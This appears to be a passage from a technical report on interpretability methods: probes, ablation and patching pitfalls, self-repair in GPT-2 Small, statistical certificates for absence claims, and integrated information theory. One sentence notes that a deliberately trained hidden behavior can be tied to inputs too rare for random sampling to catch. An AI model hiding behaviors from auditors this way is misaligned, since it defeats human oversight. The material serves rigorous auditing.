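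The degree of a polynomial probe still has to be chosen. A degree-1 probe misses whether a and b are equal, but a full degree-2 probe on a vector of 2,048 coordinates has about 2.1 million coefficients and can easily overfit. Lee and Kondor met this problem when they probed Pythia-410M for whether a subject and verb agree in number, using the scores of simpler probes on the two words. A linear combination of the scores achieved an AUROC of 0.755, and a full degree-2 probe achieved 0.872. A restricted degree-2 probe, with a single product of two linear readings, reached 0.955.

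The exact result also covers only the final layer. Earlier layers may have other symmetries, and Lee and Kondor suggest that these could permit richer families of probes. In a hidden layer of ReLU units, for example, reordering and rescaling the units does not mix them, so a probe that reads a single unit still works after both changes if its weight and position are adjusted to match. The principle limits which probes can be used, but controls are still needed, and even a probe that satisfies it shows only that a quantity is decodable.

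### What a probe adds to a claim of tracelessness

A single successful, well-controlled probe refutes the claim that a quantity leaves no trace if the record includes activations, but not if it includes only the output. For x between −1 and 0, the 2×3 network has a trace of x in h2 but not in y. The count in the vision transformer's final-layer patches likewise leaves a trace in the activations but not in the output. Both quantities are decodable but unused, and a monitor that reads activations could report either.

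A failed probe supports a much narrower claim, for example, that no linear probe trained on 10,000 examples at the last position of layers 10 to 20 did better than chance. An investigator can make this result more informative by adding an artificial signal of known strength to the activations and checking that the same procedure finds it. This gives a rough estimate of how strong a signal of that form the search would have detected.

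A collection of probes has the same limit. Eleven linear probes respond to at most eleven independent directions, even if the vector has thousands of coordinates. Lee and Kondor built eight probes on one model, six for categories of harm, one for toxicity and one for sentiment, but none for privacy violations. They then transferred the probes to a model from another family. They detected privacy violations in the second model with an AUROC of 0.68 using only the directions that the eight probes read, and 0.93 using the whole vector. Much of the signal therefore lay in directions that none of the probes read.

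## Removing a quantity: why no change in the output may still hide an effect

To learn whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can read, an investigator has to change the quantity and check whether the output changes. The output can appear unchanged even if the network uses the quantity, because the investigator chose an uninformative replacement, measured the wrong part of the output, or removed something that another component could compensate for.

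### Choosing a replacement

Every ablation replaces a component's value with another, because later layers need some value to compute with. The usual replacements are zero (zero ablation), the component's average value (mean ablation) and its value on another input drawn at random (resample ablation). In activation patching, the investigator instead chooses the other input, usually one that differs from the original in a single respect.

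The choice matters even in the 2×3 network, where y = 3·h1 and h1 = 2x for positive x. For test inputs of 1, 2 and 3, h1 is 2, 4 and 6, and its average is 4.

| x | Normal y | y after zero ablation of h1 | y after mean ablation of h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 0 | 12 |

At x = 2, mean ablation leaves y unchanged, although y depends entirely on h1. Over all three inputs, the changes are +6, 0 and −6, which average to zero, so an investigator who reported only the average would still find no effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this cancellation by averaging the absolute size of each change.

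Mean ablation also misses constant contributions. If a unit outputs 5 on every input, its mean is 5, and the replacement is identical to the original. Zero ablation would detect this unit, but zero may lie far outside a component's normal range, and it isn't necessarily neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacements on a common scale. They use pairs of prompts that are identical except that one makes a true statement and the other a false one. For a replacement value v,

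dose = (v − m) / d

where m is the midpoint of the component's values on the two prompts, and d is half the difference between its value on the current prompt and its value on the partner. A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 removes the difference between the prompts.

Suppose a neuron is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so m is 4. On the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of (0 − 4)/1 = −4, which pushes the neuron far past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, it is a dose of (0 − 4)/(−1) = 4, which strengthens the signal the investigator meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs. If the dataset mean is 4 and the neuron's values on another pair are 5.2 and 5.0, the dose on the first prompt is (4 − 5.1)/0.1 = −11. Trying several values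 within the component's normal range, including its value on the paired prompt, is therefore more informative than any single ablation.

### Direct and total effects

The total effect of a change is what happens to the output when everything downstream responds as usual. The direct effect is what remains when the investigator holds some intermediate quantity at its original value, which blocks every path through that quantity. The two can differ completely, as in this network:

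u = x

v = u

y = x + u − v

At x = 2, all of these are 2. If an investigator sets u to 0, v also falls to 0 and y stays at 2, so the total effect is zero. If she sets u to 0 but holds v at 2, y falls to 0. The unit u affects the output along two paths that cancel, so changing u alone cannot alter y, but breaking the link between u and v can.

A report of a direct effect needs to specify what was held fixed, because researchers make different choices. In a transformer, the final normalization divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the whole vector, so every component can influence every logit through this divisor. Stolfo and colleagues hold the divisor fixed when they measure direct effects. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a component's output from the final residual stream and lets the divisor change.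 It compares this measure with direct logit attribution, a common shortcut that keeps the original divisor. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average discrepancy between the two was 49 percent of the average effect size. The discrepancy was zero in a version of the model with a constant divisor.

### A path through the final normalization

Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons for which the divisor matters a lot. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer that had unusually large outgoing weights but barely influenced the logits directly. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons probably did something useful indirectly.

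The explanation lies in the output matrix. A singular value decomposition splits the residual stream space into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches it. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th. The matrix shrinks vectors in the remaining dozen or so directions almost to zero, so these directions form its effective null space. The neurons in question, known as entropy neurons, add to the residual stream almost exclusively in these directions.

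Adding to a direction that the output matrix ignores still makes the vector longer, and normalization divides the vector by a number proportional to its length (leaving aside GPT-2's extra step of subtracting the mean). Suppose the final vector is (3, 4, 0) and the output matrix ignores the third coordinate. The vector's length is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the model is choosing between two tokens and one leads by 2 logits, that token has a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent. If an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate, the length becomes √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. After normalization, the first two coordinates are 5/13 of what they would be without the neuron, and the logit gap falls to 2·5/13, or about 0.77. The same token still leads, but its probability falls to 68 percent. An investigator who held the divisor at its original value would find a gap of 2 with or without the neuron.

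To test this in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the loss, first normally and then with the divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the divisor was fixed. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating them changed how the model spread its probability over tokens but rarely changed the most likely token, so a test that recorded only that token would miss most of their effect.

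Baroni and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the path. They replaced the changing divisors in GPT-2 models with constants, one normalization step at a time, and fine-tuned the models between replacements so that they could adapt. In the original GPT-2 Medium, mean-ablating each of three entropy neurons changed the loss. In the version with constant divisors, this effect disappeared, as the proposed mechanism predicts. The effect was also much weaker, though still present, in a control model that had ordinary fine-tuning but kept its normalization, so fine-tuning probably accounts for part of the drop.

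If multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the output matrix gives values near zero, this rules out only a direct effect on the output. The neuron may still affect the output through normalization. To test for that, the investigator has to run the rest of the forward pass normally and measure all the output probabilities.

### Backups that hide one another

With redundant components, even the total effect of removing one can be zero. Consider a network with these three units:

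p = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − p)

n = ReLU(−x)

y = p + b + n

At x = 2, p is 2, the other two units are 0, and y is 2.

| Units set to zero | y at x = 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| p | 2 |
| b | 2 |
| n | 2 |
| p and n | 2 |
| p and b | 0 |

Unit p produces the answer, b produces it if p fails, and n has no effect for any positive x. Testing one unit at a time would make all three appear inert.

Patching in the opposite direction reveals p's effect. At x = 0, all three units are zero, and copying in p = 2 from the run on x = 2 raises y from 0 to 2. Inserting a component's value into a run where a behavior is absent can thus reveal redundancy that removal hides. This doesn't reveal b's effect, because b is zero in both runs.

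Wang and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in the language model GPT-2 Small, which usually completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help produce the right name, but when the researchers ablated them, backup heads took over. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a similar effect between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. The general term for such compensation is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed it partly to normalization and partly to neurons that normally counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

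Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the handover in GPT-2 Small. In the intact model, the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three name movers reduces this lead only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The size of the drop alone would therefore greatly underestimate how much the name movers contribute to the lead in the intact model.

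To find backups, Gong and colleagues first remove a known set of primary components. They then score every other component by

effect of ablating it after the removal − effect of ablating it in the intact model

In the toy network with p as the primary set, b scores 2 − 0 = 2 and n scores 0 − 0 = 0. (The actual method measures a weighted squared change in the logits.) They also prove that no score based only on a component's activation, output derivative and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. For positive x, b and n are both zero, both have an outgoing weight of 1, and removing either one alone changes nothing, so these scores can't tell them apart. Only b takes input from p, but the scores don't use incoming weights.

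On GPT-2 Small, the method separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ablating one head at a time in the intact model. Measuring effects only after removing the three name movers gave 0.76. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method was responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. Holding the normalization divisors fixed raised the method's AUROC to 0.98, so changes in vector length don't explain the result.

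This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because researchers originally identified these backups in much the same way, and a score close to the original definition reaches 0.97. A more independent test is to remove the name movers and then hold the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they cannot compensate. Holding these heads fixed reduced the right name's lead by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In twelve tests, the score's rank correlation with the repair each head performed was positive eleven times but averaged only 0.12.

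The method also requires knowing which primary components to remove. An investigator who knows the name movers can find their backups with a few runs per candidate. But someone who claims that a model has no component of a certain kind doesn't know what to remove first, so she faces the same combinatorial explosion as someone trying to prove that a circuit is robust.

### Compensation or standing opposition

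Ahmad and colleagues dispute the usual view that some components switch on to repair damage. Suppose a core neuron adds 10 to the lead of "True" over "False", and a second neuron responds to the core neuron's signal by subtracting 4, so the lead is 6. If an investigator removes the core neuron's signal, the second neuron stops subtracting and the lead falls to 0. The lead drops by only 6, although the core neuron contributed 10 directly, because the second neuron's contribution rises from −4 to 0. The second neuron follows the same rule throughout, even though this rise looks like compensation for the loss.

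They tested this idea in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to different doses and measured how much each of 81 downstream directions then contributed to the right answer. They fitted a straight line to each direction:

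contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they contributed more as the core signal weakened. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B opposed the right answer by 5.7 in the intact model and supported it by 8.7 at an extreme dose. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. Changes in normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation checked.

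Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a response that was already present before the ablation. Their data cover one task and one answer position, which they acknowledge, and they chose directions whose weights favor or suppress words related to truth. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the pattern. A straight-line response also doesn't show that a component was active beforehand. In the toy network at x = 2, b rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 as p falls from 2 to 0, yet b contributes nothing in the intact network. Standing opposition differs from a dormant backup in what the component contributes before any intervention, so a model may well contain both.

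An ablation can understate what a component does, but the weights can help an investigator draw up a short list of other components to remove along with it. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core neuron's output direction matches the incoming weights of each downstream direction. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model. The alignment does not capture indirect connections.

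### Effects that the intervention creates

An intervention can also err in the opposite direction, by producing an effect that never occurs in normal operation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units whose activations are (x, 0, x). The output is

y = 0·(first unit) + 2·(second unit) + 1·(third unit)

so y = x, and only the third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is zero for every input.

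Suppose an investigator patches only the part of the activations that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0), from a run on x = 3 into a run on x = 1. The activations are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), so they differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (1, 1, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, 1), so y becomes 2·1 + 1 = 3, the same output as for x = 3. The patch worked by turning on the second unit, which is never on otherwise, so she would be wrong to conclude that the direction (1, 1, 0) normally carries x to the output.

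Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as the investigator intends. The patch was meant to make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order, and so prefer the wrong name. They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the wrong name led on average.

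| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction in the right name's lead |
|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the right name's lead, yet patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that lead, although the model chose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases. The MLP has 3,072 activations, which its outgoing weights convert to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything downstream. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the learned direction, most of the effect disappeared, as it would in the toy network. For a direction in the residual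 stream, most of the effect remained after the same test, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses that direction.

Cancellation could also explain the MLP result. The layer might contain two parts that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair.

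Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network supports the first objection to some extent. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the hidden coordinates can give the "illusory" direction the role of the third unit, so the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" depend on the choice of coordinates. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. This reply is a good reason to keep the distinction for claims about a particular component, but a weaker one for claims only about what information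 reaches the output.

*Whose Effect Is It?*, by Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), offers a test that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. It compares patching along a learned direction with patching the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, and in the linear toy network they add up exactly. Patching along (1, 1, 0) raises y by 2, patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 2, and patching the third unit raises it by 2, for a total of 2. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

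In six models with up to a billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained to make the desired answer more likely had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when another part of the same layer was patched too. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of switching the entire input. When they trained the directions to match the effect of the whole state instead, most of the excess disappeared, so it came largely from an objective that rewards bigger effects.

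A larger effect from patching a direction than from patching the whole state doesn't by itself prove that the direction is wrong, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect. But a successful patch along a learned direction shows only that some intervention at that place can affect the output, not that the network uses that place on normal inputs. Editing the weights raises the same problem. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple weight edit, so an edit can change a model's answer about a fact even if the edited layer never stored it.

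### Checks before accepting "no effect"

Once the claim specifies the interventions, the inputs and a tolerance, the investigator can go through the following checks, starting with the simplest.

1. Measure how far each replacement moved the component. If the component barely changed, an unchanged output is uninformative. Several values from its normal range are better than one, and zero ablation is also needed if a constant contribution would count as an effect.
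2. Let the rest of the network respond normally, record all the output probabilities, and average the absolute changes. The most likely token is a sufficient record only if the claim is about that token alone.
3. Repeat the test with the normalization divisors held fixed, and again with the attention weights held fixed. An effect that appears only when something is fixed is a sign of cancellation.
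4. Insert the component's value into runs where the behavior is absent, as well as removing it from runs where the behavior is present.
5. Remove the component together with others that could replace or oppose it, beginning with those whose incoming weights align with its output. Compare the result with the effect of removing those others alone.
6. If a learned direction seems to show an effect after all, patch the whole state at the same place, and repeat the original patch without the direction's disconnected part.
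7. Apply the same procedure to a component with a known effect that is hard to detect, such as an entropy neuron or a backup head in GPT-2 Small. If the procedure misses that effect, its failure to find one elsewhere is weak evidence of absence.

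## How many experiments it takes to certify an absence

Suppose a component passes all of these checks, and replacing it on 500 prompts never changes the model's most likely token. If replacing it would change the token on 1 prompt in 1,000, there is still a 61 percent chance that 500 trials would show no change. Whether 500 trials are enough depends on how rare a change the investigator wants to rule out.

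### Trials without a change

Let p be the probability that the replacement changes the output on a randomly drawn prompt. The probability of seeing no change in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. She wants to claim that p is below 0.001, with at most a 5 percent risk of making this claim if it is false. The false case that is hardest to catch is p = 0.001, because a larger p would produce changes more often. So she needs

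0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 20 / ln(1/0.999) = 2.9957 / 0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2

which means 2,995 trials without a single change.

Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. Since ln 20 is about 3, and ln(1/(1 − p)) is about p when p is small, they use the rule of three: after n patients without the side effect, the upper limit on its probability is 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A limit of 1 in 1,000 thus takes 3,000 patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero observed events do not show that a treatment never causes the effect, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* offers a formula for error levels other than 5 percent. The calculation above gives these numbers of trials:

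| Claim | At 5% error | At 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Changes fewer than 1 output in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Changes fewer than 1 output in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Changes fewer than 1 output in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody has observed.

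No number of trials brings the limit down to zero. Suppose the investigator asserts that p is exactly zero whenever 10,000 trials show no change. If p were one in a million, 99 percent of such experiments would show no change, and each would lead her to a false claim. Requiring a billion trials wouldn't help, because p could be one in a hundred billion. Only a proof from the network's equations can establish that an effect is exactly zero.

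### Information distance

He and colleagues have turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory of what experiments can establish about a network's mechanism. Their paper is a recent preprint, and nobody appears to have published a criticism or an independent replication yet. Its main ideas come from established statistics, and anyone can check the figure of 2,995 by hand, but the experiments described below are reported only in the paper itself.

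In this theory, a mechanism is the rule that gives the probability of every outcome after every intervention. A design lists what the experimenter may set and record. A claim is a statement that some number computed from the mechanism is on one side of a threshold, such as "p is below 0.001". A certificate is a rule for when to assert the claim. It must guarantee that if the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it is at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. The examples here use α = 0.05.

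To earn that guarantee, the investigator has to distinguish the true mechanism from every mechanism that would make the claim false. The hardest one to exclude is the one whose results look most like the truth. He and colleagues measure the difference by the average evidence per trial. If an outcome has probability 1 under the true mechanism and 0.999 under a rival, seeing it provides ln(1/0.999), or 0.0010005, units of evidence against the rival. In general, the evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(P‖P′), which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities when the true mechanism produces the outcomes. The information distance is

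D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ w(a) · KL(P(a, θ) ‖ P(a, θ′)) ]

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that makes the claim false, a is an available experiment, and w(a) is the share of trials given to it. The minimum is strictly a greatest lower bound, which no single θ′ has to reach. The investigator divides her trials among the experiments so that she can rule out the θ′ that is hardest to distinguish from θ as quickly as possible.

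If D* is greater than zero, any certificate that is sure to lead to the claim needs an average of at least log(1/α)/D* trials. He and colleagues also prove that a suitable certificate comes close to this minimum when α is very small, even if the investigator knows nothing about the mechanism in advance. For the claim that p is below 0.001, when p is in fact zero, the minimum is 2.9957/0.0010005, the same 2,994.2 as before. (Their proof assumes that every outcome has some chance of occurring. This fails for a component that never changes the output, but the direct calculation covers that case.)

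If D* is zero, no certificate yields the claim with probability above α, whatever the sample size. With α = 0.05, ignoring the data and asserting the claim at random 5 percent of the time would work as well. "The effect is exactly zero" is such a claim, because it would be false if p were 0.001, 0.000001 or any smaller positive value, and the evidence per trial against these alternatives shrinks toward zero as p does. Sampling can therefore certify only that an effect is below a stated size.

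Showing that an effect exists is much easier. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, one changed output is enough to show that p is not zero, because a component with no effect could never cause it. With p = 0.001, the first change appears after 1,000 trials on average.

Certifying an absence also takes more trials when there is a small effect within the tolerance. If p is 0.0005, the claim that p is below 0.001 is true, but certifying it takes at least 19,500 trials on average, because results from p = 0.0005 are much harder to distinguish from results from p = 0.001 than results from p = 0 are. Close to a threshold, D* is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials. An investigator who expects a small effect can avoid many of these trials by choosing a looser tolerance at the start.

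### When to stop

The count of 2,995 is valid only if the investigator does not start again from zero when an output changes, say at trial 700. If p is 0.001, each attempt has about a 5 percent chance of reaching 2,995 trials without a change. In 20 attempts, she has about a 64 percent chance of at least one such run, which would appear to confirm the false claim, and that chance approaches 100 percent as she makes more attempts.

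The certificates that He and colleagues use avoid this problem. After each trial, the investigator computes

E = (average probability of the results so far, over a fixed mix of mechanisms) / (highest probability of the results so far under any mechanism that makes the claim false)

and asserts the claim when E reaches 1/α, which is 20. If the claim is false, E never exceeds the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the investigator may look at the results after every trial and stop whenever she likes.

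This flexibility requires more trials. If the mix gives equal weight to every p from 0 to 1, then n trials without a change give E = 1/((n + 1) · 0.999^n). This reaches 20 after about 12,400 trials, four times as many as the fixed count. However, an occasional change does not end the experiment, and she can still certify the claim if p is below 0.001.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives similar guarantees for a simpler task, estimating a score, such as the average effect of a patch, for one explanation that a researcher has already proposed. In Asiaee's experiments, methods that adapt to the variability of the results needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than methods that assume the greatest possible variability. Asiaee also found that some apparent differences between interpretability methods were too small for the data to support.

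### Which inputs the count covers

A certificate applies only to the population of prompts the investigator sampled from. Suppose a component matters only for prompts about French contract law, where it changes every output. If 1 in 10,000 prompts in that population is about French contract law, the component changes 0.01% of outputs, and a certificate that it changes fewer than 0.1% is correct. But at a Paris law firm where half the prompts are about French contract law, the same component would change half the outputs.

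The rule of three also applies to subgroups, which makes it easy to spot those that were tested too little. If 60 of the 2,995 prompts were in French, the upper limit for French prompts is 3/60, or 5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for all prompts. The rule also requires the trials to be independent. Running one prompt 2,995 times through a deterministic network gives the same result each time, so it counts as one trial.

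An investigator who suspects a particular kind of input can sample it more heavily, and Asiaee shows how to reweight the results so that the guarantee still holds. But the guarantee applies only to a stated mix of inputs and interventions, so it can't compensate for replacements that barely changed the component. Someone who deliberately trains a hidden behavior into a model can also tie it to an input so rare that random sampling will practically never include it.

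### Two networks with the same behavior

More trials don't help when the record is uninformative. The looped network and the chain from the beginning of the report illustrate this with integrated information, written φ. Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies consciousness with φ.

The loss that φ measures depends on where one cuts the system. The calculation first finds the past state and the next state that the system's present state constrains most. It then severs connections in every permitted way, 150 ways for four units, and replaces each severed input with noise. It selects the cut with the least loss per severed connection, and φ is the total loss from that cut, subject to a cap.

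In the looped network, each of the four units reads the other three. If we write the states as 1 and −1, a unit's next state is the product of the three states it reads, except that it sometimes comes out with the wrong sign. Let the starting states be s1 to s4. Without errors, units 2, 3 and 4 become s1·s3·s4, s1·s2·s4 and s1·s2·s3 after one update. At the second update, unit 1 becomes the product of these:

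(s1·s3·s4)·(s1·s2·s4)·(s1·s2·s3) = s1³·s2²·s3²·s4² = s1

because every square is 1. The network thus returns the input it received at unit 1. With errors, it does so 57.8 percent of the time. The chain simply copies its input from one unit to the next, and He and colleagues chose its error rate so that the input also arrives intact 57.8 percent of the time after two updates.

For an observer who only sets the input and reads the output after two updates, D* is therefore zero for the claim that the looped network's φ is above zero. The looped network's φ is 0.28 bits because every cut damages it. The chain's φ is zero because nothing feeds into its first unit, so cutting the connections into that unit does no damage. Recording a single interior unit makes D* positive, and recording all four reduces the trials needed for odds of 20 to 1 from about 17 to about four.

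The two networks match only at that delay. An observer who read the outputs after one or three updates could tell them apart. But for any delay the observer chooses, any such looped network has a feed-forward twin that gives the same outputs at that delay and has a φ of zero. Making one copy of the looped network's units for each time step, and connecting each copy to the next, produces this twin.

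### What this means for claims about machine consciousness

The unfolding argument, which Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog published in 2019 as an objection to IIT, is based on replacing loops with a series of copies. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) explains that researchers cannot observe consciousness directly and have to infer it from reports or behavior. If a looped system and its unfolded twin behave identically, they also give identical reports. But IIT implies that one is conscious and the other isn't, so no report could show whether IIT is right about the pair. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) concludes that nobody can test the theory's predictions directly.

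*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes feed-forward twins that are no larger than the original, which weakens a possible objection that a twin built from many copies is too large and artificial to matter. The paper proposes that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to two systems whose states follow one another in the same pattern, a test that φ fails. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports that critics have challenged the argument's premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds.

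He and colleagues conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that behavior cannot distinguish the two implementations. An experimenter can tell them apart by recording an interior unit. This is correct, but it answers a different question from the one Doerig and colleagues raised. The recording shows which network has the higher φ, but not which is conscious or whether φ has anything to do with consciousness. He and colleagues acknowledge that their question is about measurement, not metaphysics.

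The result means that nobody can infer from a machine's conversations whether it has a high φ. A language model trained on human text will produce the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious. The same limit applies to other kinds of internal organization that theories associate with consciousness, such as feedback loops, or a global workspace that makes information available to many processes at once. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* points out that if a workspace is defined only by its function, a giant lookup table could implement one, and nobody has yet worked out which input-output functions would count.

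An investigator with internal access could establish that a system has no integrated information, for example by showing from the wiring that some part receives no input from the rest. For someone who already accepts integrated information theory (IIT), this would be good evidence that the system is not conscious, but it would be weak evidence for anyone else.

### One unrecorded unit

Even with internal access, failing to record a single unit can leave φ almost unknown. Suppose an experimenter sets all four units of the looped network but records only units 1, 2 and 3 after one update. Unit 4's reliability, the probability that it computes its product correctly, affects only its own next state, which she doesn't record. Her data therefore look the same whatever that reliability is, although φ may be anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits.

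More data can't narrow this range. A valid 95 percent interval must contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time, whichever of the two extremes it is. Since the data are the same in both cases, the interval must contain both extremes at least 90 percent of the time, so its average width is at least 0.9 × 1.13, or 1.02 bits. No four-unit system can have a φ above 1.21 bits, so such an interval would be almost uninformative.

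However, 1.13 bits is the worst case and arises only when all four units have exactly the same reliability. When the three recorded units had reliabilities of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, the minimum average width was about 0.30 bits, excluding exact ties. The experimenter can also close the gap easily by waiting for a second update, when the errors of unit 4 reach the units she records.

In a five-unit version with two unrecorded units, more recording time is no longer enough to determine each hidden unit's fidelity, which is 0 if the unit ignores its inputs and 1 if it never makes a mistake. He and colleagues prove that recordings of any length depend on the two hidden fidelities only through their product, so 0.4 and 0.8 give the same data as 0.5 and 0.64. As with the 2×3 and 6×1 networks, setting one hidden unit once distinguishes the two cases.

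### Why a comfortable margin can mislead

Even full access to a system doesn't guarantee a feasible experiment, because some quantities change abruptly. Suppose one cut severs three connections and does 0.27 bits of damage, while another severs ten and does 0.89 bits. Both do about 0.09 bits of damage per connection, the figure the calculation uses to choose between them. A tiny change in one unit's reliability can therefore switch the chosen cut and raise φ from 0.27 to 0.89 bits.

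Just above such a jump, φ exceeds 0.5 by 0.39 bits, but for an almost identical mechanism it does not exceed 0.5 at all. In simulations, moving 64 times closer to the jump raised the median number of observed updates needed for certification from 24,000 to 176 million, while the margin above 0.5 fell only from 0.43 to 0.39 bits.

The same is true of circuit size. He and colleagues define it as the smallest number of attention heads whose activations, when copied from a run with a different answer, make the model prefer that answer in more than a set share of cases. They measured it at a threshold of 90 percent on the name task in GPT-2 Small and in five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed. All six were at least 98.9 percent accurate, but GPT-2 Small needed three heads and the others needed two. Certifying that two heads suffice took a median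 of 391 interventions in one of the five models, where the best pair succeeded 97.5 percent of the time, and 43,756 in another, where the best pair succeeded 90.7 percent of the time.

An investigator can't avoid running this many experiments by estimating the circuit size from a small sample. When hundreds of candidate sets fall just short of the threshold, some will exceed it in the sample by luck. When the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this shortcut led to a false claim 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

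### Some set suffices, or no smaller set does

He and colleagues then tested the theory on seven larger language models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the name task, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated each set's success rate in a pilot study. They registered claims in advance of the form "some set of at most k heads suffices", and predicted the number of experiments each claim would require.

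They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 percent of the certified claims. The three uncertified claims all involved the smallest model at a threshold of 98 percent, where the most-tested sets succeeded 98.04 to 98.10 percent of the time. According to the theory, even the 200,000 interventions allowed may be too few when the success rate is that close to the threshold.

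The 220 successes don't mean that most claims about circuits are true, because He and colleagues registered only claims that had already held up in the pilot. They do show that a pilot can predict how many interventions a certificate will need. The low number of interventions per claim excludes the search. The certificates used about 335,000 interventions in total, while the searches and pilots used about 8 million, although each of these took less compute. The claims also cover narrow populations of prompts. The capitals task, for instance, used 67 countries and six sentence templates.

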